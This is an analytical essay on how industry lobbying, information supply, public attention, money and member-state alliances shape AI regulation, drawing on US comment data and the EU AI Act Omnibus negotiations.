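The most detailed study of information in AI policy comes from the United States, where a federal agency that plans a rule must normally publish it, invite public comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They kept 2,664 after removing comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unreadable files. They then used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

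Companies cited less in their comments than any other type of organisation did. If they were overwhelming regulators with technical material, we would expect them to cite the most. The table gives each group's citations as a multiple of the number in a business comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
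| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | No clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Companies mostly cited websites, while their associations cited far more law and government material. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which companies speak from experience and associations make the legal case. They also note that companies often call for evidence-based policy, which they find hard to reconcile with the companies' thin citations.

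Companies did not stand out for citing their own work either. About 56% of the 779 commenters in that part of the study cited something from their own organisation, and 38 of them accounted for over half of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. About 42% of citations to research articles were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed when the comment was submitted, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. When companies cited their own research, they mostly cited preprints, but that finding rests on only 117 citations.

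Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. They borrow two terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "honest broker" widens the range of options in front of officials, while an "issue advocate" narrows it. They place civil society organisations nearer the first type and businesses nearer the second. Their data cannot establish this, because they did not record which options each comment endorsed, and an organisation can cite many papers that all support the same option.

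A larger problem with using citations to measure information is that private knowledge has no source to cite. In exchange theory, the most valuable information is what officials cannot get elsewhere. If a developer told an agency how often its safeguards had failed in internal tests, the comment might contain no citations. If it linked to a technical report on its own site, the study would probably count the link as a website. The low figures for business therefore show that companies add little to what an official could find in a library, but companies may still have valuable private information to offer. Companies can also inform officials through private lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, where Tran and colleagues believe industry has an enormous advantage.

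### Why information about AI costs officials more

Officials can eventually check for themselves whether most products are safe. An inspector can buy a lift and test it with weights. With an advanced AI model, the developer holds the training data, the internal test results and the records of what went wrong in use. Outsiders can test the released model, but they cannot easily learn what the developer tried and rejected. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that effective oversight of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, needs deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide.

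Other industries also lack information about the AI models they use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a company that builds a product on someone else's model must help users interpret its output and detect failures, but the AI Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough for this. A medical device maker can tell officials how hospitals use its scanner and how inspectors already check it, but it may know little about the model inside. So if industries gain influence by supplying information, frontier developers should have more influence than manufacturers on questions about models, and less on whether an existing product law is good enough.

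Officials can reduce this dependence by seeking information from other sources. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) was first published as a draft for expert feedback and received more than 60 submissions, with academia, industry and civil society each providing at least a quarter. Outside experts can comment on the reasoning in such a report, but they cannot supply a developer's unpublished test results.

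### Writing the technical standards

In the EU, industry also supplies information by helping to write technical standards. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, for example, but does not say how to measure accuracy. Standards fill this gap. Under Article 40, authorities presume that a high-risk system that meets an officially recognised standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. The people who draft the standard therefore decide much of what those requirements mean in practice.

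JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Gardhouse and colleagues report that most of its members come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, because they lack the money or do not know that they can. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" only if the standards process fails. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the standards give general accuracy metrics and advice on method but set no minimum threshold, so the provider decides how accurate its system must be. A manufacturer could value that freedom nearly as much as an amendment to the Act, and no parliament has to vote on it.

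The number of industry members on the committee does not prove that industry weakened the standards. Industry has long played a large part in EU product regulation, and companies disagree with one another, since a testing company earns money from tests that a manufacturer pays for. It would also be hard to set one accuracy threshold for both exam-scoring software and software that guides a surgical robot.

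The standards also affected the timetable. In 2026 they were still unfinished, and were expected in the last quarter of the year. Gardhouse and colleagues, citing the AI Omnibus's own recitals, call this delay a key factor in the decision to postpone the high-risk duties. The case fits poorly with the exchange argument, in which camps win by supplying information. Companies gained up to 16 months because officials lacked technical information they needed. The work may have been slow only because it was hard, and companies that had sent nobody to the committee gained as much time as those that had.

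### Whether information persuades

A link between supplying information and winning has at least two possible explanations. Officials may learn something and change their minds, or they may already know what they want and welcome material that supports it. Either way, the winning camp will have supplied plenty of information. Without it, officials would have written a different rule in the first case and much the same rule, with a weaker justification, in the second.

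Some evidence for persuasion comes from officials. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which they said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, on rules it proposed from 2010 to 2022. The agency responded more to better comments, but no more to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others. If officials only wanted to please powerful people, they should have responded more to the chairs.

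But Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, and a citation may not show that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies want a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

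Commenters may also be writing for the courts. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites earlier research which found that organised interests tend to send massive comments that seem designed to fill the record for later litigation. A long submission could help a company even if it never convinced an official. It would also inflate any measure of information based on length, though probably less so in Klüver's EU data, because consultation responses have less legal weight in the EU.

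When agencies change a rule, the changes are often small. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests for substantive change succeeded much less often. Agencies answered objections to a rule's legal basis in great detail but rarely changed the policy because of them.

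*Lost in Translation* (2025) compared government consultations on AI in three countries. In Australia, individuals were the largest group of respondents, at 36% compared with 24% for firms. The paper nonetheless argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI, which agrees with Flöthe's finding that information about public preferences brings little influence.

Two of Klüver's side results also support the second explanation. Groups were far less likely to succeed on justice and home affairs than in other fields, and Klüver infers that governments largely make those decisions without outside groups. The AI Act's exemption for defence and its lighter duties for police may have a similar cause, since governments run these services and have little need for lobbyists to explain them. In the first stage, groups organised at European level had 25% higher odds of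 success than national ones. Klüver notes that the Commission prefers such groups and even helps to pay for founding them. When the Commission finds advice from a group it has funded helpful, it has to some extent chosen that advice.

The evidence supports a limited role for persuasion better than it supports either extreme. Information seems to change details and definitions more easily than it changes officials' goals. An industry could plausibly use it to get a clearer definition of "safety component", but would probably need already sympathetic officials to get its whole sector moved to Section B. Information should matter most in the delegated acts for products still in Section A, because those acts depend on detailed comparisons with each product law, and the manufacturers and their inspectors know those laws best.

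## The view that business wins when the public is not watching

Few voters will follow the delegated acts on Section A products. That may help manufacturers as much as the quality of their information does, because officials will hear few people contradict them. The Oxford political scientist Pepper Culpepper based a theory of business influence on this lack of public attention in the book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. Its chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) summarizes the theory as "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

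### How quiet politics works

Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, so managers care a great deal about these rules, while most voters never think about them. The four countries ended up with very different rules. According to Understanding Society's review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), Culpepper found that in each country the managers of large firms got the rules they favoured, often against strong political opposition. Culpepper thinks this explains the differences better than which party governed or how interest groups lined up.

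Culpepper calls an issue low-salience if the average voter considers it unimportant compared with other political issues. Politicians then win few votes by mastering the subject, and journalists have little reason to learn it. Both defer to managers, who already know it and often sit on the committees that write the rules. In 1997, for example, the Dutch Peters Committee drew up a voluntary code of good practice for companies. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members came from pension funds, the Amsterdam Stock Exchange and an association of listed companies. None came from the unions. Companies largely ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance cite the committee as a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper counts it as a success for managers, whose main aim was to keep their defences against takeovers.

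Managers lose this advantage when an issue draws public attention, as accounting firms' conflicts of interest did after the Enron scandal. Politicians can then gain votes by taking up the issue, reporters learn the details, and the public expects a solution that managers may dislike.

Culpepper's theory overlaps with Klüver's exchange theory, but Klüver's implies that a camp with a larger share of the information should do better whether or not the public is watching. Under Culpepper's, the same submission could decide a quiet issue and count for little on a noisy one, so industry should get its best results in annexes, delegated acts and technical standards. The committee that drafts the European AI standards has an industry majority and closely resembles the Peters Committee.

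Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, cites research showing that Denmark's dominant unions use the same methods as business. So any organisation with expertise and regular access to officials may have the same advantage when the public is not watching.

### What the European data show

Business does worse than citizen groups on EU laws overall, but the gap is smaller where interest groups disagree little or the European Parliament's role is restricted. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) quantified both effects in *Interest group success in the European Union*. They placed positions on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured success relative to the rule that would apply without a new law.

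In one case, on car tyre noise, the car and tyre makers wanted no reduction (0) and environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). The law ended up at about 75, so the makers lost 75 points and the environmental groups gained 75. The table shows average scores for all issues and for four subsets.

| Issues | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| High conflict among interest groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
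| Low conflict among interest groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament legislates jointly with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament is only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Companies did much better when there was little conflict or when Parliament was weak, but they outscored citizen groups only when Parliament was weak. When Dür and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as an advocate's technical knowledge and its distance from the Commission's position, companies and citizen groups did about equally well in both settings. On the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, the average business score was 7.7. The absence of opponents therefore helped companies avoid losses and make modest gains, but it did not give them the dominance that Culpepper describes.

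The result is also about conflict, meaning how far apart the advocates' positions were, which is an imperfect measure of public attention. Advocates can disagree bitterly without the public noticing. Tyre noise, for example, split them into three camps but probably changed few votes.

Dür and colleagues counted newspaper reports on each proposal and found no relation between coverage and advocates' success. This is weak evidence against Culpepper, because they tested whether coverage helped advocates in general. If it helped citizen groups and hurt companies, the two effects could cancel out. Their sample also contained few quiet issues, because all but six of the proposals had to appear in at least two of five leading newspapers to be included.

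Stevens, whose study covers the earlier stage at which issues reach the EU's agenda, did separate business from citizen groups. Citizen groups had an advantage over business only when they attracted media attention, and business lost influence when its lobbying became public. *Influence, affluence and media salience* reports a similar pattern for money. It uses surveys of 183 lobbyists about 41 EU issues to test the expectation that rich groups have an advantage behind the scenes that shrinks as coverage grows. The results confirmed that money matters and that its effect depends on media coverage.

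### Why measures of attention disagree

Culpepper defines salience by what voters care about, but researchers rarely have a survey for each issue and often count news articles instead. These counts are easy to collect, even for past years. Because the hundredth article adds less than the first, Dür and colleagues took the logarithm of their counts, so a rise from 2 articles to 20 has the same weight as a rise from 20 to 200.

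An article count still measures what editors print, and the readers may not be typical voters. Two of the five newspapers in that study, *Agence Europe* and *European Voice*, specialised in EU affairs, so a proposal could score highly because people in Brussels were reading about it. Dür and colleagues also counted coverage of whole proposals, though most of the lobbying concerned particular issues within them. If newspapers printed 60 articles on the AI Omnibus in a month, with 50 about fake nude images and two about machinery, this method would give both issues a score of 60.

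Surveys measure voters' opinions directly, but the answers depend on the question. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, asked people how important the regulation of technology companies was to them personally. They cite Miller, Krosnick and Fabrigar, who argue that personal importance is stable because it is tied to people's sense of who they are. Views on which issues matter to the country shift more easily. During a scandal, article counts and answers about the country could therefore rise sharply while answers about personal importance hardly changed. Surveys also ask about broad subjects, because few respondents would have an opinion on Annex I.

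Junk found that whether diverse coalitions did better depended on how many lobbyists were active on an issue. That number is different from public attention, since a dull rule that costs an industry billions could attract hundreds of lobbyists and almost no interest from voters.

Measures of an issue's salience can differ widely depending on whose attention they track. The machinery transfer nearly brought down the Omnibus negotiations, so it was among the most salient AI issues of the year for lobbyists and governments, but it was probably close to invisible to voters.

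### Whether campaigners can create attention

Even if public attention weakens business, campaigning to attract it may not help opponents of an exemption. *Quiet offence, passive defence?* examined which of 138 interest groups influenced the agenda on 53 EU issues. Groups that wanted change gained from more inside lobbying, meaning direct contact with officials, but not from more outside lobbying, such as public campaigns. Groups that wanted to keep an issue off the agenda did best by staying passive.

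This is compatible with Stevens's finding that media attention helps citizen groups, because appearing in the news is different from campaigning to get there. *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy* (De Bruycker and Colli, 2023) cites earlier research which found that single groups have little power over salience or public opinion. The paper combined surveys of lobbyists, 737 statements in the media and EU opinion polls on six climate issues. Groups were more likely to get what they wanted when their position matched public opinion, and when they had more money. The paper cites a 2019 study by De Bruycker and Beyers as finding the same about public opinion.

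Public campaigns are therefore most likely to work for groups that already have public support. Six issues from one field that had been in the headlines for years are too few to show what happens on obscure issues, where a group may have majority support that nobody has measured and that officials can ignore at little risk.

Scandals can shift public opinion on regulation in ways that campaigners usually can't. Culpepper and colleagues tested this in a survey experiment with 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some read a news article about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained private data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The others read a neutral article about a well-known retailer. Both groups then answered four questions about regulating technology companies, on a scale from 1 to 5.

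In all four countries, people who read about the scandal wanted more regulation, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. They also rated the issue as more personally important, contrary to what the research on stability would suggest. Anger accounted for part of the increase in support, and people on the left and right reacted similarly. Among centrists and conservatives who read the article, the share strongly supporting regulation rose from 36% to 50%.

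The experiment is good evidence that coverage of a scandal changes minds, because participants were randomly assigned articles to read. It is weaker evidence about policy, because people answered soon after reading a long article that they might have skipped in daily life, and no legislator had to respond to them. The scandal was also five years old when the surveys began in 2023, so many respondents probably already knew about it, and a more recent scandal might have a larger effect.

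Public support on its own may achieve little. In *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, Culpepper told Gultasli that large majorities favour some form of AI regulation but meaningful regulation has not emerged. In Culpepper's view, reform also needs "policy entrepreneurs", people inside or outside government who have a proposal ready when a scandal breaks. One was the Californian property developer Alastair McTaggart, who used the anger over Cambridge Analytica and the threat of a referendum to push for a state privacy law. The law passed in 2018, and when amendments risked weakening it, McTaggart won a referendum in 2020 that protected it.

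### The ban on apps that make fake nudes

The AI Omnibus is a clear example of a scandal changing an AI law. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not ban "nudifier" tools, which turn pictures of real people into fake nudes. That winter, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual deepfakes. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, puts the number of cases in the millions and explains that they prompted both Parliament and the member states to intervene.

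The final deal therefore added a ban on nudifiers, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Providers must take measures to prevent their systems from generating such content, so the ban affects makers of general image tools as well as makers of apps built for the purpose. The European Parliament put the nudifier ban in the headline of its press release on the final vote and mentioned machinery in a line further down.

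Legislators had a reason not to ban nudifiers, because other laws already covered part of the problem. Caroli lists the directive on violence against women, national criminal law, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Manufacturers made much the same argument about their products, which product safety law already regulated. In the same negotiation, this argument helped take machinery out of Section A but did not stop a new ban on nudifiers. Public attention is a plausible reason for the difference, and it fits Culpepper's theory.

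Public attention is not the only plausible reason. Few companies would want to defend nudifiers in public, and the ban probably costs most of the AI industry little, so it might have passed after a much smaller scandal. Machinery, by contrast, is a large industry with powerful allies. Still, the Grok scandal is probably why the ban is in this particular law, since the Commission had not proposed one and the scandal broke during the negotiations.

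The ban may even have helped industry elsewhere in the same law. According to Caroli, Parliament's left wing, a minority, used its political influence on the ban and counted on the Commission and the governments to block the exemptions that the right wanted for regulated products. That nearly failed when Germany won over other governments. Culpepper's theory deals with one issue at a time, but negotiators trade issues against each other, and winning a prominent issue can leave fewer people to fight over less visible ones. An industry may therefore have a better chance of getting an exemption in a bill that also contains something the public cares about.

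### When attention helps business

Culpepper's original rule accounts for how much attention an issue gets but not for which side that attention helps. A front-page story about factory closures adds as much to a count of media coverage as one about fake nudes, but it puts very different pressure on legislators.

Culpepper's later work recognises that business can also win when the public is watching. In Switzerland, business associations united against a popular initiative on inheritance tax and argued that it would kill small and medium-sized companies. The press took up the argument, which helped to turn voters against the initiative. Swiss business was also united on immigration and executive pay, but lost the votes on both. The difference seems to be that voters could sympathise with a family firm that might not survive the tax, but not with a chief executive who might get a smaller bonus.

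Business also has to stay united once an issue draws public attention. When it was clear that the British government would impose structural reforms on large banks after the financial crisis, the banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought over the rules that affected it most. Officials can use such divisions to play companies off against one another.

Competitiveness has been industry's most useful theme in AI policy. Caroli describes the Omnibus as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law to make Europe more competitive, which draws on a report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally lobbied other governments and the Commission on the manufacturers' behalf, but his involvement doesn't show that public attention helped business. More likely, the public was paying attention to the economy but not to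 Annex I. Manufacturers could tie a technical request that few voters understood to a popular goal without having to defend the details in public.

If so, the combination helps an industry more than silence does, because it gives politicians a reason to act as well as freedom from scrutiny. Probably more industries can use it than frontier developers would like. A machine maker can point to factories in many towns, while a company like xAI must first explain how its success would benefit Europe. The evidence for the mechanism is still thin. It comes from one negotiation and one Swiss vote, and only one of the twelve product groups in the negotiation got what it wanted.

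The scandal experiment gives a hint about the opposite case. One of its four questions asked whether regulation should increase even if this meant fewer breakthroughs like the iPhone, and combined support across the four questions rose after people read an article about Facebook. But none of the questions mentioned jobs and the article included no reply from industry, whereas voters in a real dispute would hear about jobs and hear industry's side.

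### What happens when the attention fades

Culpepper considers scandals temporary interruptions of business dominance, and American bank regulation provides an example that involves exemptions. He tells Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, how Senator Carl Levin drew public attention to a complicated subject in 2010. Levin's staff went through about two million emails from the investment bank Goldman Sachs and found employees disparaging products the bank was selling to clients. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad financial reform, but did not want to be seen defending Goldman Sachs. They gave up their resistance within days, though they still disliked the bill.

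Even then, small community banks got an exemption, and Culpepper says the bill could not have passed Congress without it. So noisy politics did not rule out relief for companies the public had no quarrel with. In 2018, eight years after the hearings, legislators freed more banks from some of the requirements, including Silicon Valley Bank, which ran into a crisis in 2023.

The EU has treated smaller companies similarly. According to Caroli, extending their concessions to small mid-caps was one of the less contentious changes in the Omnibus.

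## The view that money and friendly governments decide

An industry association with forty staff in Brussels can follow a delegated act for a year, while a consumer group with three people mostly has to work on whatever is in the news. Quiet politics therefore favours organisations that can afford to work on one issue for a long time. Several campaign groups go further and claim that spending and private access determine the rules. A related claim is that firms win when a large member state adopts their cause as national policy, because the state has votes in the Council.

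Rich companies often have friendly governments, so a single victory can seem to support both claims. But if money decides, the biggest spenders should get the exemptions, whereas if governments decide, exemptions should go to industries that a large state considers vital, even if those industries spend little.

### What companies spend on lobbying the EU

Organisations that lobby the EU declare their yearly lobbying budgets in a public register, and two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, add up the entries. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) gives their totals for the digital industry as €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, a rise of 56%. The 2025 total covers 733 registered groups (TechCentral.ie, 2025), an average of about €200,000 each, while Meta, the largest spender, declared €10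 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which had recently arrived in Brussels, added to the increase.

The 2026 figures look lower because LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counts only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million in lobbying spending. The 23 from the digital industry together spend €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020. That is more than finance (€66.75 million), energy (€52 million) or chemicals and farming (€46.5 million).

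Nobody checks these declarations thoroughly. LobbyControl found that at least 16 of the 189 corporate entries above €1 million were implausibly high, and it suspects that some large groups report too little. The register covers only lobbying of the EU institutions, so it omits what companies spend on lobbying ministers in Berlin or Paris.

Even accurate figures would be weak evidence of influence, because companies spend more when a law threatens them. The digital industry spent €113 million on lobbying in 2023, the year negotiators agreed on an AI Act that regulates general-purpose models despite industry opposition. The top-spending sector also did not get the largest concession in the AI Omnibus. Legislators moved only machinery out of Section A, and LobbyControl's report has chapters on the digital industry, finance, energy and chemicals but none on machinery. However, manufacturers also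 pay for lobbying through groups such as the Federation of German Industries, which declares at least €3.5 million.

### Private access and the Omnibus I study

Campaigners have better evidence on access than on money. LobbyControl cites a count by the news service Table.Media. In 2025, companies and business associations had 69% of lobbyists' meetings with commissioners' cabinets (their personal staff), while non-governmental organisations had 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. While drafting the Digital Omnibus, the package that contained the AI Omnibus, the Commission held five "reality checks", closed workshops on how existing rules work in practice. Of the 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

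The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an analysis in January 2026 claiming that the package was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies. The two groups compared the Commission's text with the companies' demands and found close matches. But the companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta later complained that the package "falls significantly short".

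The most detailed study of access concerns a different law, Omnibus I. Adopted in February 2026, it weakened two EU directives that require large companies to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers for environmental and human rights abuses. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, analysed who had met the people responsible for the law. It used a database of every lobby meeting that the Commission and members of Parliament publish, matched to the lobby register. The data cover the Commission from December 2024 and Parliament from July 2024, both until 1 October 2026.

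The main evidence for this view is a roundtable on 6 February 2025, which the Commission held in place of a public consultation, 20 days before it presented the proposal. The Commission did not publish the participant list, and Transparency International EU got it only 17 months later, through a formal request for documents. The 110 organisations represented came from only 12 of the 27 member states. At least two thirds represented business, and 13 were non-governmental organisations. The participants made up 0.5% of registered lobby organisations but accounted for more than a tenth of all Commission lobby meetings published since December 2024, so the roundtable mostly brought in people who already had access.

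Small businesses were the official reason for the reform, but they and their associations had less than 4% of the meetings held by the responsible commissioner (Valdis Dombrovskis), his cabinet and Parliament's lead negotiator (Jörgen Warborn). The final directive covered far fewer companies than before and dropped the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable, later claimed that the supplier directive had been "modified because of our advocacy".

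This is good evidence that the consultation was lopsided. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reached a similar conclusion and found maladministration, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *EU watchdog slams Commission’s undemocratic environmental rollbacks*. Verstl's *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* (2026) reports that the Commission disputes the study's charge.

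The study is weaker evidence that access caused the outcome. Meeting records show who was in the room but not what anyone said or whether it changed the text. They are also incomplete, because Commission officials do not have to publish meetings they initiate to gather facts. They cannot explain why the reform began, since Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it in November 2024, a month before the study's Commission data start. Officials who had already decided to cut the rules may have invited people who agreed. ExxonMobil's boast is the kind of claim Dür warns about, because a company has reasons to exaggerate its influence to shareholders. The Good Lobby's *The fossil fuel lobby machine's playbook*, which is also critical of industry, calls the link between lobbying and the Omnibus outcome a striking correlation and concedes that causality in policymaking is always complex.

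Whatever the cause, the same procedure may be used again. Kergueno and colleagues warn that the Commission's new guidelines on lawmaking would let a single commissioner waive consultation and set no rules on balance for targeted meetings such as reality checks. The next request to move a product out of Section A could then be written into a draft law before any opponent had heard of it.

### How AI companies try to influence policy

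Meetings and budgets are only the visible part of corporate influence. To study the rest, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts came from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most.

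| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding researchers, or supplying the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: the prestige of technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
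| Media capture | 7 |

Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel at the time. Most of the methods the experts described cost money but do not resemble buying influence. A company might pay for a workshop where officials learn which AI risks to worry about, or publish its own safety policy before legislators draft a law, so that they start from the company's version. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else involved.

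The experts interviewed worried mostly about weak regulation or none, and one mentioned exemptions for particular companies. This contradicts a popular theory, which came up in only three interviews, that big AI developers want strict rules to keep out smaller competitors. Even so, most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Industry influence is hard to prove, for the reasons given above. Harm to the public interest is also hard to prove, because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, ranging from competitiveness to preventing harm, and an exemption could serve one goal and damage another.

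Seventeen opinions cannot show how often each channel works. Respondents choosing from a list may pick channels they have read about, and people inside the companies might have answered differently. The interviews took place before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so they provide little evidence of how companies behave once a law applies to them.

### When an organisation's money matters

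The main objection to the claim that money decides is that an organisation's own resources seem to predict little about its success. Klüver found that a camp's combined economic power matters but a single member's does not, and Egerod and Junk found that camp size has an effect after accounting for resources. *The people versus the money* (2024) lists other studies with similar results. One, on 98 cases of policymaking in the US Congress, found that lobbying expenditure had only a small effect. Another surveyed 776 lobbyists and found no significant relation between what groups spent and whether they got what they wanted.

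Resources may matter only under certain conditions, however, and an average over all issues would hide this. *Influence, affluence and media salience* tested one such condition, media coverage, and the researchers later published the predicted probabilities. In *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, Stevens and De Bruycker (2020) counted a group as influential if it said it was and at least one other group on the same issue agreed. They used staff size as a proxy for wealth.

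| Staff | Chance of being influential on quiet issues | Chance on issues with heavy media coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 25% |
| 50 | 70% | 7% |

Their explanation resembles Culpepper's. They add that finding out what the public thinks often takes fewer resources than producing technical expertise, so small groups can compete once journalists take an interest. On the financial transaction tax, one such prominent issue, a savings banks' association with more than 30 people in Brussels had no influence, while a debt campaign network with five had a significant effect.

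The figures are estimates from a statistical model, and few groups employ close to 50 people in Brussels, so the 70% probably depends on a handful of organisations. Like Junk's 50 issues, the 41 came from opinion polls, so pollsters thought even the ones with little press coverage were worth asking about. If the pattern holds for more obscure issues, wealth should matter even more in a dispute over how the toy safety law relates to the AI Act.

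*The people versus the money* used the same issues and lobbyists but measured influence by the share of respondents who named a group as influential. Across all issues, the predicted share was 10% for a group with one employee and 25% for a group with 50. Staff increased influence only when at least half the public agreed with the group. Public agreement alone did not help poor groups, which lacked the money to make use of it. An industry with money should therefore avoid publicity if its request is unpopular, but can accept it if the request is popular.

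Defenders of the money claim also argue that money has its effect at an earlier stage than most studies cover. *How Economic Resources, Lobbying Capacity and Group Type Shape Lobbying Influence* (2021) traces this argument to American political scientists of the 1960s, who held that the powerful win by keeping issues off the agenda, so that they never come to a vote. Nearly all of Wei and colleagues' interviewees named agenda-setting, which fits the argument. But when Stevens tested it on the EU's agenda, citizen groups did better than business. His explanation is that technical expertise is more useful when officials are writing the details than when they are deciding what to act on. The argument is more convincing for the AI Omnibus, because simplification was already the Commission's priority and companies needed only to supply the list of rules to simplify.

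The other reply is that money can buy allies. In September 2024, Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI", which was presented as the voice of European business. According to LobbyControl, at least a third of the signatories were Meta employees, received money from Meta or had a close partnership with it. A study that controls for the number of allies would attribute the letter's effect to that number and conclude that Meta's budget did not matter. Money may therefore play a larger role than the published results suggest, though nobody knows how many coalitions formed this way.

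### Why a large member state is such a strong ally

Companies with money to lobby can appeal to a government's concern for the national interest. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identifies 249 instances of what it classes as capture. Companies and governments most often justified them by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires a concession. Two of Wei and colleagues' European interviewees described lobbyists who used the national interest argument to win better terms for local AI companies.

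This argument is worth making because of the Council's voting rules. The Council adopts laws such as the AI Act by qualified majority, which needs at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Any four states with more than 35% of the population can block a text. Germany has nearly 19% of the population and France about 15%, so they need only two small partners, such as Austria and Ireland. Malta and Cyprus together have less than 1%, so they would need large partners or many small ones.

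Governments seldom have to use these votes. The country that chairs the Council wants a text that will pass, so it tries to satisfy a large state before that state can organise a blocking minority. The Council's negotiators in the trilogue know which concessions to Parliament their governments would reject. A large state can also promise its support on another law in return for what it wants on this one. A company that convinces its own economy minister may gain all of this influence, which it could not get by responding to a consultation. This is one reason Germany's support for its machine makers and France's for Mistral attracted so much attention.

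Governments can block a law more easily than they can shape one. A state that wants a new exemption still needs the support of 14 others, and France did not always get it in the AI Omnibus negotiations. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty for systems judged not to be high-risk. Most governments wanted to restore it, and Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* reports that only France explicitly supported abolishing it. This also counts against the claim that money decides, because governments undid a concession in the Commission's draft, and companies had the most access at the drafting stage.

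The strength of a threat to block a law also depends on what happens if the law fails. If the Council's negotiations on the original AI Act had failed, there would have been no Act, which many AI companies would have welcomed. If the Omnibus had failed, the high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 as planned. Everyone in the negotiation knew that a government that blocked the Omnibus to get an exemption for one industry would harm all its other industries.

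A government outside the EU can help companies too. The United States has no vote in the Council, but it can impose tariffs. Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, said in February 2025 that the company would ask President Trump for help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. In March 2026, von der Leyen postponed a €1 billion fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. The postponement, which LobbyControl presents as a victory for technology companies, delayed a penalty but did not change the law. Such a threat may work better on a single Commission decision than on a text that 27 governments and Parliament have to approve in public.

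### How defence got its exemption

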